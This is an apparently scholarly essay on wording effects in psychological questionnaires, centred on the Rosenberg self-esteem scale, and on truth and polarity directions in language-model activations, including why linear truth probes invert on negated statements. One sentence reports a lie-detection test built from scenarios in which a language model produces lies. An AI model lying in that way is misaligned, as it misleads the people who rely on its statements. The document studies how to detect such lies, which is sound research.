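ECV = (sum of squared general loadings) / (sum of all squared loadings)

Omega hierarchical is the share of the variance of the total score that comes from the general factor:

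ω_H = (sum of general loadings)² / (variance of the total score)

In the bifactor version of the example, ECV is 0.49/0.65, or 0.75. For omega hierarchical, the general loadings add up to 6 × 0.7 = 4.2, which squared is 17.64. The variance of the total is the six item variances plus twice the 15 correlations, or 6 + 2 × (6 × 0.65 + 9 × 0.49) = 22.62. Omega hierarchical is therefore 17.64/22.62, or 0.78.

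With acquiescence loadings of ±0.4, ECV is again 0.75, but omega hierarchical rises to 0.89. Acquiescence cancels in the total of a balanced scale, so the variance of the total falls to 19.74 while the trait still contributes 17.64. The cancellation does not affect ECV because squaring the loadings removes their signs.

| Model | Correlation within a wording | Correlation across wordings | ECV | ω_H |
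|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bifactor, loadings 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| One trait, one wording factor | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| One trait, random intercept, loadings 0.75 and ±0.28 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| One trait, random intercept, loadings 0.7 and ±0.4 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

The top three rows describe the same data. *Italian Adaptation and Psychometric Validation of the Cardiac Distress Inventory* uses an omega hierarchical of at least 0.80 and an ECV of at least 0.70 as rough guides for treating a scale as essentially one-dimensional. By that standard, the six items pass comfortably with a random intercept and narrowly fail with two group factors. The indices measure the size of the general factor within a chosen model, so they cannot justify the choice of model.

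*Development of a healthy ageing index in Latin American countries* distinguishes omega hierarchical from plain omega, which counts every common factor as a source of reliable variance. For the bifactor version of the six items, plain omega is 0.91 and omega hierarchical is 0.78. The difference is the share of the total score's variance that is reliable but comes from the group factors. A questionnaire can therefore give very consistent scores partly because respondents react consistently to its wording.

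### Why two wordings are hard to separate from a trait

A model is identified if only one set of parameter values can produce a given Σ. The six-item bifactor model is not identified, even though it has fewer free parameters (18) than there are variances and covariances (21).

Three items with the same wording have three correlations among themselves, and their group factor has three loadings. Within limits, those loadings can fit whatever part of the correlations the trait leaves unexplained. Only the correlations between positive and negative items are left to determine the trait loadings, and each depends on the product of a positive item's trait loading and a negative item's. Multiplying the positive items' trait loadings by 1.1 and dividing the negative items' by 1.1 leaves every product the same, so these correlations don't determine the trait loadings uniquely.

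In the example, this changes the trait loadings from 0.7 for all items to 0.77 for the positive items and 0.64 for the negative ones. The group loadings change from 0.4 to about 0.24 for the positive items and 0.50 for the negative ones, and every correlation stays the same. Continuing this change until the positive group loadings reach zero gives the model with one wording factor. Infinitely many solutions lie between the original solution and that model, and some of them make the negative items look much more affected by wording than the positive ones.

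Fang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Identifiability of Bifactor Models*, show exactly when the standard bifactor model is identified. With three or more groups of items, it is enough for each group to have at least three items that load on its group factor and at least one that loads on the general factor. With two groups, one group must also be divisible into two sets of items, each with general and group loadings that are not proportional to each other, so that group needs at least four items. Qiao, Chen and Ying (2025), in *Exploratory Hierarchical Factor Analysis with an Application to Psychological Measurement*, draw the corresponding conclusion that a general factor with two or more group factors below it needs at least seven items.

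Positive and negative wording supply only two groups, so mixed-wording scales must always meet the stricter condition. The Rosenberg scale has enough items to meet it, with five worded in each direction. But more items do not help if the loadings are proportional. If every item loads at 0.7 on the trait and 0.4 on its group factor, the model is unidentified with ten items, just as it is with six. If the proportions vary only slightly, the model is identified in theory, but small sampling errors can change the estimates greatly.

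Writing reverse-keyed items in two forms could help. A scale with three direct statements, three negations and three polar opposites has three groups, which satisfies the easier condition if each group really has its own factor. The trait loadings would then have to fit three sets of between-group correlations, so multiplying one group's loadings by 1.1 would become detectable.

### The dispute over good fit

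When the loadings are proportional, the bifactor model is indistinguishable from two correlated factors, so it can fit better only when they are not. Wording effects of different strength can make the loadings disproportionate, but so can a pair of near-duplicate items. With two correlated factors, raising the duplicates' loadings also raises their predicted correlations with every item of the opposite wording. In the bifactor model, their group loadings can rise without changing those correlations. The bifactor model can therefore fit better because two items share a phrase, even if positive or negative wording has no general effect.

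Murray and Johnson (2013) raised this problem in research on intelligence, where the bifactor model's usual rival is a higher-order model. In the higher-order model, the general factor affects the items only through the group factors, which forces the loadings to be proportional. Murray and Johnson simulated test scores with small extra correlations and loadings that neither model included. As Reise and colleagues describe the result, the bifactor model fits better whenever such unmodelled complexities are present. *Are Fit Indices Used to Test Psychopathology Structure Biased?* similarly found that fit indices favoured the bifactor model when the data came from a correlated-factors model with minor misspecifications. Strauss and Preacher suggest that bifactor results may also mislead because respondents often belong to groups that the model ignores.

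A more general criticism of bifactor models is that they can fit too many patterns of data. In *On the complexity of item response theory models*, Bonifay and Cai (2017) fitted several models to 1,000 data sets drawn at random from all possible sets of categorical answers. The bifactor model and an exploratory factor model tended to fit almost anything. A one-dimensional model rarely fitted well, although it had one more free parameter, so counting parameters does not fully measure flexibility.

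Bonifay, Cai and colleagues, in *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, extended this to ordinary factor models with 16 items. They generated 10,000 random correlation matrices and counted how often each model came within a fixed distance of the data. Three bifactor models with 48 free parameters each differed considerably:

| Group factors | Share of item pairs that share a group factor | Matrices fitted |
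|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 20% | 35.0% |
| 5 | 15% | 29.6% |

Bonifay and colleagues attribute the trend to the share of item pairs that have a group factor in common, shown in the middle column. The model can adjust the correlation between two such items without changing the general factor, and larger groups contain more of these pairs. The series stops at three group factors, but with two groups of eight items, the share would be 47%. If the trend continues, the bifactor model for positive and negative wording is among the most flexible bifactor models.

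Some papers dispute that a bifactor model's good fit is suspect. *Identifiability of Bifactor Models* treats the model's tendency to fit better than its rivals, regardless of which model is true, as a sign that it is robust in practice. *On the Distortion of Model Fit* makes a stronger argument about higher-order models, which force the loadings to be proportional. If the loadings are not proportional, a higher-order model will fit worse, and the loss of fit will grow with the size of the violation. Any false constraint has this effect, so the difference in fit is no special reason to distrust the bifactor model.

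Bader and Moshagen (2022) gave the most direct defence of the bifactor model. They fitted common factor models to three million random covariance matrices and attributed the differences in flexibility mainly to the number of free parameters. They found no evidence that the bifactor model's form added further flexibility. If they are right, researchers can compare it fairly with other models by using fit indices that penalise extra parameters.

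Bonifay and colleagues reply that this design could not isolate the effect of form, because the models also differed in their number of parameters. Bader and Moshagen also used only matrices with positive correlations and discarded every matrix on which any model failed to reach a stable solution. In their second simulation, this removed about 33% of cases with nine items, 62% with 16 and 78% with 30.

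The restriction to positive correlations is a fairly weak objection for questionnaires, because the items of a reasonable scale nearly all correlate positively after recoding, and flexibility on matrices that no questionnaire would produce has little practical importance. The discarded cases are a more serious problem, since including them could have changed the comparison. It is still unclear how much more flexible the bifactor model is on realistic data when the models have the same number of parameters.

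Some comparisons avoid much of this dispute. Bonifay and colleagues compared two models with 42 parameters each, one with five correlated factors and the other a bifactor model without one of its group factors. Each model fitted about a quarter of the random matrices, but not entirely the same ones, so it would be informative if either fitted real data clearly better. Reise and colleagues suggest also looking at individual respondents, and accepting a more complex model only if it is needed to fit answer patterns that make sense. On the Rosenberg scale, they traced some of the bifactor model's advantage to implausible answers.

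Even a perfect correction for flexibility would not resolve the six-item example. A penalty for extra parameters would favour two correlated factors over the bifactor model, because they predict the same correlations with fewer parameters. But the two factors could still be either two traits or one trait measured with two wordings.

### When a wording factor absorbs the trait

In a simulation, researchers know which process produced the answers and can check whether a model recovers it. Garrido, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Wording Effects Modeling*, simulated acquiescence, two kinds of carelessness, items of unequal difficulty and mixtures of these. They compared models with a random intercept, with a wording factor for only one direction of wording, and with no correction. Ignoring the wording effects seriously distorted the estimates. The random intercept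 generally recovered the factors best, while the single wording factor performed poorly when bias affected both positive and negative items. This is expected, because when a model uses the positive items to define the trait, the trait factor absorbs their bias.

Recovering the factors is easier than recovering each person's score. Nieto, Garrido and colleagues (2021) found in *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* that adding a random intercept did not improve estimates of individuals' trait levels, although earlier work had shown that it improves fit. Modeling acquiescence on a balanced scale brings little gain because the bias already cancels in the total score.

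Careless respondents with high self-esteem give high raw answers throughout, and those with low self-esteem give low ones. In a model with a random intercept, both groups appear to have average self-esteem, with a strong tendency to agree in the first group and to disagree in the second. The supposed acquiescence factor therefore measures self-esteem among these respondents. Garrido and colleagues likewise warn that method factors can absorb trait variance, which makes the factors' correlations with outside variables hard to interpret.

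## The dispute over the second factor in the Rosenberg self-esteem scale

Beyond comparing model fit, researchers have tested the Rosenberg scale more extensively than any other mixed-wording questionnaire. They have compared its two groups of items with outside measures, followed the same people over time, looked for the same wording effect in another questionnaire, and rewritten the items so that nobody has to agree or disagree. The dispute has lasted for decades, and *Exploring the Dimensionality of the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale* (2025) calls it ongoing.

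### Ten items and three explanations

The five positive items are about being a person of worth, having good qualities, doing things as well as most people, taking a positive attitude toward oneself and being satisfied with oneself. The five negative items are about feeling like a failure, not having much to be proud of, wanting more respect for oneself, feeling useless at times and thinking at times that one is "no good at all". Only the item about pride contains the word "not", so respondents overlooking that word cannot fully explain why the negative items cluster.

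Owens argued in 1994 that the two factors reflect two kinds of self-esteem, which he called positive self-worth and self-deprecation. Other researchers assume a single trait and treat the second factor as a temporary artifact of wording. A third group also assumes a single trait but attributes the second factor to a stable response style.

### Outside measures and rival models

In 1979, Carmines and Zeller reasoned that if the two factors were different traits, they should relate differently to other variables. They correlated each factor with 16 outside criteria and never found a statistically significant difference between the two factors' correlations (recounted in Tomas and Oliver, *Rosenberg's Self-Esteem Scale*, 1999). They concluded that the scale measures one trait contaminated by a response set.

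That result is weaker than it sounds, because the two factors mostly overlap. In the six-item example from the previous section, the negative factor equals 0.87 times the trait plus 0.50 times whatever else the negative items share. If a criterion correlates at 0.3 with the trait and at 0.2 with that remainder, it will correlate at 0.26 with the positive factor and at 0.36 with the negative one. A study would need several hundred people to detect that difference reliably.

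Tomas and Oliver gave a Spanish version of the scale to 640 high school students in Valencia and compared nine models, six of which are in the table. Chi-square measures misfit, so lower is better. The fit index is the one from Woods's simulation, and its best value is 1.

| Model | Degrees of freedom | Chi-square | Fit index |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | 35 | 353 | 0.83 |
| Positive and negative factors | 34 | 235 | 0.89 |
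| General and transient factors | 34 | 136 | 0.95 |
| One trait, wording factor for positive items | 30 | 226 | 0.89 |
| One trait, wording factor for negative items | 30 | 94 | 0.97 |
| One trait, both wording factors | 24 | 56 | 0.98 |

Tomas and Oliver favoured a single trait with wording effects, especially on the negative items. But the third row suggests a narrower effect. Its "transient" factor contains only the two items about feeling useless or no good at times, and separating these two from the rest improves the fit much more than separating all the negative items from all the positive ones. In the last model, the same two items have loadings of 0.66 and 0.68 in size on the negative wording factor, while the other three negative items have loadings of 0.27 or less. A general effect of negative wording should appear in all five. Tomas and Oliver acknowledge that the two items share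 both content and wording, so we cannot tell from their data which of these makes them cluster.

Wording factors also tend to be small. A meta-analysis of 113 samples (140,671 respondents) found that the bifactor model fitted best, but its two wording factors together accounted for less than 15% of the common variance. Even so, a factor that small can reflect a real trait.

### Stability over time and across questionnaires

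If the second factor is a passing artifact, it should not persist from one year to the next. Marsh, Scalas and Nagengast (2010), in *Longitudinal Tests of Competing Factor Structures for the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale*, tested this with data on boys from 87 American high schools. The boys answered a ten-item scale derived from Rosenberg's, with six positive and four negative items, on four occasions. There were 2,213 of them at the start of tenth grade and 1,620 a year after high school. (That is a span of about four years, though the paper's abstract gives eight.)

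Marsh and colleagues compared eight models, and none was clearly best when they analysed each occasion separately. In their analysis of all four occasions together, the best model had one trait and two wording factors, both fairly stable. Across pairs of occasions, correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.62 for the positive wording factor and from 0.39 to 0.65 for the negative one, compared with 0.55 to 0.82 for self-esteem. Forcing the wording factors to be uncorrelated over time lowered the fit index from 0.98 to 0.95. They also let each item's error correlate across occasions, so a lasting quirk of a single item could not have produced the result.

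These figures are strong evidence against a passing artifact, but not for a response style over two kinds of self-esteem, since a second trait would also be stable. Marsh and colleagues call stability necessary for a response style but not proof of one. They preferred wording factors to two traits because the wording-factor model fit better, but the gap was small (0.98 against 0.97) and the model's greater flexibility gave it an advantage.

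The loadings in their preferred model also raise a difficulty. On the first occasion, the negative items loaded at 0.22 to 0.32 on self-esteem and at 0.47 to 0.55 on the negative wording factor. Squared, these loadings mean that the wording factor explained roughly three to five times as much of the variance in the answers as self-esteem did. Either these boys' answers to the negative items reflected little of their self-esteem, or the wording factor was also measuring part of it.

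In the model with two correlated factors, the correlation between the positive and negative factors rose from 0.44 on the first occasion to 0.58 on the last two, as the participants got older. Marsh had found a much larger change with age in earlier work on children aged 7 to 11. Positive and negative items about the same self-concept were almost uncorrelated among the youngest children but correlated at about 0.6 among the oldest. Within each school year, children with better verbal skills coped better with the negative items. At least in young children, part of the split seems to come from difficulty with the negative wording.

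A general response style should also appear in other questionnaires. In 2006, DiStefano and Motl analyzed responses from 757 adults to both the Rosenberg scale and the Social Physique Anxiety Scale, which measures worry about how others judge one's body. Both scales showed an effect of negative wording, and the two effects correlated significantly. Marsh and colleagues report that the effects were also related to personality measures, including fear of negative evaluation and self-consciousness. DiStefano and Motl took this as support for a response style. But people who tend to judge themselves harshly may do so about their bodies as well as their worth, so a questionnaire unrelated to the self would have been a better test.

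### Replacing agreement with full sentences

Xijuan Zhang and Victoria Savalei changed the questionnaire itself. In their Expanded format, each item is a list of complete sentences, and respondents choose the one that describes them best. The item about failure, for example, becomes five sentences running from "very much a failure" to "very much a success". Respondents no longer rate their agreement with a statement, and the items no longer have a positive or negative direction. In *Improving the factor structure of psychological scales*, Zhang tested the format on the Rosenberg scale, a conscientiousness scale and a depression inventory. All three needed fewer factors than in the agreement format, with similar reliability and similar correlations with related measures.

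Zhang, Tse and Savalei (2019), in *Improved Properties of the Big Five Inventory and the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale*, repeated the experiment with 1,159 students, randomly assigned to the agreement format or one of three Expanded versions. In the agreement format, splitting the Rosenberg items into positive and negative factors improved the fit considerably (a chi-square difference of 87). In two of the Expanded versions, the differences were 0.0 and 0.4, no more than chance would produce.

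In the third Expanded version, it was 17. This version listed the options from low to high self-esteem for the originally positive items and from high to low for the originally negative ones. If some people favour whichever option comes first, this arrangement will shift scores on the two groups of items in opposite directions, much as acquiescence does. The researchers compared the other two versions and found signs of an order effect in four of the ten items, but they considered order effects on the Rosenberg scale negligible overall because the general fit of the three versions was similar. The order of the options may still have been enough to bring back a faint second factor with no change in content.

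Zhang, Zhou and Savalei (2023), in *Comparing the Psychometric Properties of a Scale*, extended the comparison to six versions and randomly assigned 1,909 students among them. Some original items were hard to convert, so they also wrote two new agreement versions whose wording matched the alternatives more closely. One kept the mixture of positive and negative items, and the other made every item positive. In the table, the two factors are always the originally positive and originally negative items, and "contradictory answers" means that a respondent's highest and lowest item scores differed by at least three points on the five-point scale.

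| Version | Chi-square improvement from two factors | Correlation between the factors | Respondents with contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, original | 44.1 | 0.87 | 61% |
| Agreement, reworded, mixed | 59.2 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Agreement, reworded, all positive | 1.0 | 1.01 | 31% |
| Full sentences | 1.1 | 1.02 | 8% |
| Question, all options labelled | 0.5 | 1.01 | 13% |
| Question, only end options labelled | 0.1 | 1.02 | 12% |

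Two distinct factors cannot correlate above 1, so the estimate slightly above 1 here means that the model's two factors were the same factor. The split between positive and negative items therefore disappeared in every version without mixed wording. The drop in contradictory answers is harder to interpret, because answers varied less in the alternative formats, which alone makes large gaps between items rarer.

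The scale did not become perfectly one-dimensional, however. Exploratory analysis still suggested two factors for the all-positive agreement version, but these grouped the items by content. This conflicts with a Spanish study of 390 students, which found a single factor once all the items were positive. The items about feeling useless and no good also remained unusually closely related in every version, including the one with full sentences. For the original scale, adding an error covariance between these two items to the one-factor model raised the fit index from 0.91 to 0.95, slightly above the two-factor model's 0.94.

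Zhang and colleagues suggest that this pair of negative items may have produced most of the apparent advantage of two factors. That seems right for the original scale but not for the reworded mixed version, where two factors still fitted better (0.91 against 0.89). A second study of 6,332 students, who were not randomly assigned, found the same pattern for both versions. The original second factor therefore appears to combine an effect of wording with narrower content that two of the negative items share.

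This experiment is stronger evidence than a comparison of model fit because it changes the suspected cause, the format. Rival models can fit the same answers equally well, whereas changing the format should remove a wording effect but not a difference between two traits. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed in self-esteem to begin with.

A serious objection is that an item running from failure to success treats the two as opposites. Someone who often feels successful and often feels like a failure has to choose a point in between, so the format could hide a real second trait. A fairer test would use separate questions about how often people feel successful and how often they feel like a failure, again without agreement options. If two factors still appeared, acquiescence and confusion over negative items would be poor explanations for them.

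### The case for two meaningful factors

Alessandri and colleagues proposed in 2013 that both wording factors have psychological content. In their view, the positive factor reflects self-competence, or how people judge their own abilities, and the negative factor reflects self-derogation, a strongly negative feeling about oneself. They also accept a general self-esteem factor, which the older idea of two kinds of self-esteem did not include.

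*On the Factor Structure of the Rosenberg (1965) General Self-esteem Scale* tested this reading. In one study, 357 Italian university students completed the scale and reported their grades. Each student also brought someone who knew them well, and both rated the student's depression, aggression and helpfulness. General self-esteem predicted less depression (−0.63), and the negative factor separately predicted more depression (0.32). The positive factor predicted grades (0.21), but general self-esteem did not (0.05). Neither wording factor predicted aggression or helpfulness. The researchers had predicted this pattern from their earlier work.

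The apparent conflict with Carmines and Zeller may arise because they compared whole factors, in which the shared trait could hide smaller differences, whereas a bifactor model separates out that trait and tests what remains. The link with depression is also hard to dismiss as a habit in how students answer questionnaires, because the depression measure combined their own ratings with ratings by their friends.

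In another study, 565 adults rated themselves on the Rosenberg items, and a friend or colleague rated them on the same items reworded in the third person. The same three factors appeared in both sets of ratings. Agreement between the two raters was high for general self-esteem and moderately high for the wording factors. If a wording factor came only from how a person reacts to negative sentences, it should not match someone else's ratings of that person.

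This is probably the best evidence for content, but it is not decisive. Friends and colleagues often have similar schooling and may read questionnaires in similar ways. The researchers could have checked this by having the friends rate themselves too. If a friend's wording factor were much the same whoever they were rating, it would mainly reflect the friend rather than the person being rated. Some of the agreement could also come from the items about feeling useless and no good, since a friend may well notice such moods.

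### Why a lasting factor need not be content

Defenders of the content reading also point out that wording factors persist for years, predict other variables and, on other questionnaires, are moderately heritable. These findings make random error or a passing mood a poor explanation, but they do not show that the factor is part of self-esteem.

Verbal skill is stable, partly heritable and related to school grades. If it also affects how well people handle negatively worded items, it will produce a wording factor with all three properties. Suppose this factor correlates at 0.5 with verbal skill, and verbal skill correlates at 0.4 with grades. If nothing else connects the factor to grades, the two will correlate at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, even though the factor contains no information about self-esteem.

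Acquiescence could work in a similar way, since Jordan found more of it among students with lower verbal ability. But neither process readily explains the Italian result for grades. Verbal skill should mainly affect the negative items, but the positive factor was the one that predicted grades. Acquiescence raises agreement with positive items and tends to go with lower achievement, which would make the correlation negative. The self-competence reading fits the result better, although it rests on one modest coefficient and self-reported grades.

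To find out whether a factor reflects content, researchers need evidence that would differ depending on which explanation is correct. The table lists the results expected under each explanation.

| Evidence | Two kinds of self-esteem | Passing artifact | Stable response style |
|---|---|---|---|
| External correlates | differ between the factors | differ little | may differ |
| Stability | second factor persists | second factor fades | second factor persists |
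| Recurrence across scales | mainly on related subjects | perhaps on the same day | on unrelated subjects too |
| Change of format | second factor remains | second factor disappears | second factor disappears or weakens |

Recurrence on unrelated subjects and a change of format can separate a second trait from a response style, whereas external correlates and stability cannot. Combining a change of format with external correlates would give stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues nearly did this in their second study, which gave the same students both an agreement version and an alternative version but included no outside measures. If the negative factor from the agreement version predicted friends' ratings of depression after researchers accounted for the full-sentence scores, the full-sentence format would be failing to measure something real.

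## The second truth dimension in language models

Researchers who study language models can vary a statement's truth and negation separately and measure how the activations change, because they know which statements are true and which contain a negation, whereas researchers who study the Rosenberg scale have to estimate self-esteem from the same answers that wording may have distorted. Bürger and colleagues varied truth and negation in this way in 2024 and summarised the result in an equation with two truth directions. Researchers can use the equation to work out when a probe trained on affirmative statements will fail on negated ones, and what has to change inside the language model for the probe to work on both.

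### The equation

Each statement gets two labels. The truth label τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The polarity label *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation at the last token is then approximately

activation = μ + τ t_G + τ*p* t_P

where μ is the average activation for statements with the same topic and polarity. Along the general truth direction, t_G, every true statement lies on the same side of the average. Along the polarity-sensitive truth direction, t_P, true affirmative statements lie on one side and true negated statements on the other. Both t_G and t_P are lists of numbers as long as the activation itself. They have a length as well as a direction, and the length reflects how far apart true and false statements lie.

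The word "not" also changes the activation in ways unrelated to truth, and those changes go into μ. Along t_P, "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Australia" lie on opposite sides, although both are affirmative. A direction that only detected "not" could not separate them.

For affirmative statements *p* is +1, so the equation becomes μ + τ(t_G + t_P). For negated statements it becomes μ + τ(t_G − t_P). Each polarity therefore has its own truth direction:

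t_A = t_G + t_P for affirmative statements

t_N = t_G − t_P for negated statements

One can estimate t_A as half the difference between the average activations of true and false affirmative statements, and t_N the same way from negated statements. Then t_G is half the sum of t_A and t_N, and t_P is half their difference. Bürger and colleagues fitted t_G and t_P together by least squares, which gives the same result when the four kinds of statement are equally common.

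On a single topic, the equation fits any four averages, because any two directions can be written as the sum and difference of two vectors. It is a testable claim about the language model only if the same t_G and t_P must fit many topics, including topics not used to estimate them.

### Why a probe inverts

Suppose t_G has length 1, t_P has length 1.5, and the two are at right angles. After μ is subtracted, each activation can be described by its position along t_G and its position along t_P. A probe that uses the difference of averages on affirmative statements scores an activation by multiplying the first position by 1 and the second by 1.5, then adding the results.

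| Statement | Truth | Position along t_G | Position along t_P | Score from t_A | Score from t_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | 1 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia | false | −1 | −1.5 | −3.25 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | false | −1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | true | 1 | −1.5 | −1.25 | 1 |

The probe gets both affirmative sentences right by a wide margin and both negated sentences wrong. In general, its score for a true negated statement is

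t_A · t_N = (t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

where |t_G| and |t_P| are the two lengths. A false negated statement gets the same score with the opposite sign. The probe inverts when t_P is longer than t_G, drops to chance when they are equally long, and works on both polarities when t_G is longer. This holds at any angle between t_G and t_P.

The last column of the table shows that a usable t_G is present in the same activations on which the affirmative probe gets every negated sentence wrong, so a probe's failure does not imply that t_G is missing.

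The relation between t_A and t_N can also be expressed as a cosine, which is 1 when two directions coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. If t_G and t_P are orthogonal (at right angles), t_A and t_N both have a squared length of |t_G|² + |t_P|², and so

cos(t_A, t_N) = (|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²)

In the example this is −1.25/3.25, or about −0.38. The orthogonality assumption holds exactly when t_A and t_N are equally long, which means that true and false statements lie equally far apart in both polarities. If the gap is smaller for negated statements than for affirmative ones, the formula is only approximate.

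Researchers cannot tell t_G and t_P apart using affirmative statements alone, because the two appear there only as their sum. Vicidomini (2026) confirmed this in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, testing Qwen2.5-1.5B on 45 pairs of affirmative sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". One direction separated true sentences from false ones with an AUROC of 0.938, and adding a second lowered it slightly to 0.931.

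### Training on both polarities

A difference-of-averages probe trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements finds the average of t_A and t_N. The t_P terms cancel, just as acquiescence cancels in the total score of a questionnaire with a balanced key, and t_G remains. If a share *q* of the training statements is affirmative, and half of each polarity is true, the probe finds

t_G + (2*q* − 1) t_P

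once the averages μ have been subtracted. A share of 1 gives t_A, and a share of one half gives t_G.

Training on a few negated statements may therefore not be enough. With the lengths in the example, the probe keeps inverting on negated statements until they make up about 28% of the training set. This may partly explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes stayed near chance after they added some negations, though the formula applies only loosely to those probes because they were not linear.

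Marks and Tegmark tested the remedy before anyone had written down the equation. They trained probes on affirmative city statements, with or without the negated versions, and measured average accuracy on their other sets of statements. Adding the negations raised accuracy, mostly because the probes got better at classifying negated sentences about Spanish words. Adding "smaller than" sentences to "larger than" sentences also raised accuracy, although neither set contains "not" and the test sentences had a quite different structure. In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, probes trained on both kinds of comparison classified over 95% of the affirmative Spanish sentences correctly.

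In the 70B model, difference-of-averages probes trained on both sets of city statements did poorly, the one exception that Marks and Tegmark could not explain. Cancelling t_P removes one source of error, but other features of the training sentences can still distort the direction.

Bürger and colleagues turned the idea into a classifier called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). As described in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), TTPD first estimates a truth direction from centred activations, then fits a separate probe that tells affirmative from negated statements. A final classifier uses each activation's positions along these two directions to decide between true and false. The second direction represents polarity itself and is distinct from t_P. It is useful because affirmative and negated statements can have different averages along t_G, so the best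 threshold for one polarity can be wrong for the other.

The two papers estimate the truth direction slightly differently. *Trilemma* uses least squares to predict the truth labels from the activations, whereas Bürger and colleagues predict the activations from the labels. The results can differ because the first method, like a fitted probe, tilts the direction away from overlapping features.

Bürger and colleagues found the two-dimensional pattern in all three models they studied, Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. Their statements covered six topics: cities, animal classes, chemical symbols, inventors, Spanish translations and miscellaneous facts. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, reused this collection and reported that it contained 5,202 statements. Both teams tested a probe by leaving one topic out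 of the training data and measuring accuracy on that topic, which could show that the equation does not hold for new topics.

The final version of Bürger and colleagues' paper reports 94% accuracy both on simple statements and on more realistic lies. The realistic test used 52 scenarios written by Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues, in which the language model itself produces the lie. These results were strong evidence in 2024 that a direction common to both polarities exists, and that researchers can find it with a few thousand short sentences. But the results came from a single chosen layer of each model, and the balance between t_G and t_P depends heavily on the layer.

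### From opposed to aligned

Marks and Tegmark had already seen this dependence when they plotted city statements and their negations in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for the negated statements was opposite to that for the original statements. The two directions became roughly perpendicular around layer 12 and lined up in later layers.

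In the terms used here, their explanation is a competition between t_P and t_G. One feature, perhaps how closely a city and a country belong together, correlates positively with truth in affirmative statements and negatively in negated ones. Another correlates positively with truth in both. If only the first varies much, the two axes point in opposite directions, and if both vary a lot, the axes lie at an angle. The same result follows from the equation, which gives a right angle when the two lengths are equal.

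Marks and Tegmark found a similar progression across models of different sizes, using sentences such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". LLaMA-2-7B grouped the sentences by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty". In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false sentences separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", and in LLaMA-2-70B they separated in the same direction. The equation covers this case if *p* stands for the choice between "larger" and "smaller", so a second truth dimension can arise without negation.

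Wording alone could explain the opposition in the 13B model, since Garg's classifiers, which used only the words, also inverted between these two kinds of sentence. The agreement in the 70B model is harder to explain by wording, because a cue that reverses between the two sets cannot produce a common direction.

These plots show the order of events but not the sizes of the two directions. Poulis and colleagues measured the sizes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, by calculating the share of truth-related variance in the activations that each direction explained at each layer. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the cosine formula to these shares, assuming that t_G and t_P are orthogonal and that the shares are proportional to the directions' squared lengths.

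| Layer | Share explained by t_P | Share explained by t_G | Implied cosine between t_A and t_N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 | −0.58 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | 0 |
| 16 | smaller than t_G's, and falling | larger than t_P's | positive |

The implied cosines are consistent with how the probes trained on affirmative statements behaved. In layers 4 to 10, where t_P dominated, these probes tended to classify true negated statements as false and false ones as true. Their accuracy recovered once t_G became dominant. The probes' directions also became more similar from one layer to the next in the later part of the model, so t_G seems to change little once it has formed.

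The two shares add up to about 0.48 at layer 7 and 0.66 at layer 12. So although t_G and t_P account for the difference between the polarities, about half of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and about a third at layer 12 lie outside the plane they define.

Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, a close relative of this model. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace found there reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. The main part of this conclusion is convincing, because the same order, from opposed to aligned, appears in an older model from the same family, which other researchers examined with a different method.

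The title of Bürger and colleagues' paper, *Truth is Universal*, means that the pattern recurs in different language models. This can be true even if the pattern is prominent only in some layers of each model, so the transition across layers contradicts the title less than it might seem. The transition also matters to people who build probes. Bürger and colleagues followed a common rule and chose the layer where true and false statements lie furthest apart compared with the spread within each group. In this case, the rule led to the layer where t_P was as large as t_G. When Poulis and colleagues applied the rule to different tasks, it selected different layers.

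Their claim that early probes "primarily capture sentence polarity" is less convincing. From layer 4 on, these probes separated true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly, which polarity can't explain because all affirmative statements have the same polarity. The early probes must be using something that differs between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Australia" and whose relation to truth reverses when "not" is added.

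### Smaller, larger and newer models

Vicidomini's results for layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B show how strong the second dimension can be in a small model. He wrote each fact in four forms (true affirmative, false affirmative, true negated and false negated) and tested his directions on facts he had not used to estimate them.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| AUROC of the affirmative direction on affirmative statements | 0.981 |
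| AUROC of the affirmative direction on negated statements | 0.079 |
| AUROC of the general direction on negated statements | 0.954 |
| Cosine between t_A and t_N | −0.415 |

If t_G and t_P are orthogonal, a cosine of −0.415 means that |t_P|² is about 2.4 times |t_G|² (1.415/0.585). t_P is then about 1.6 times as long as t_G, close to the ratio in the Paris example.

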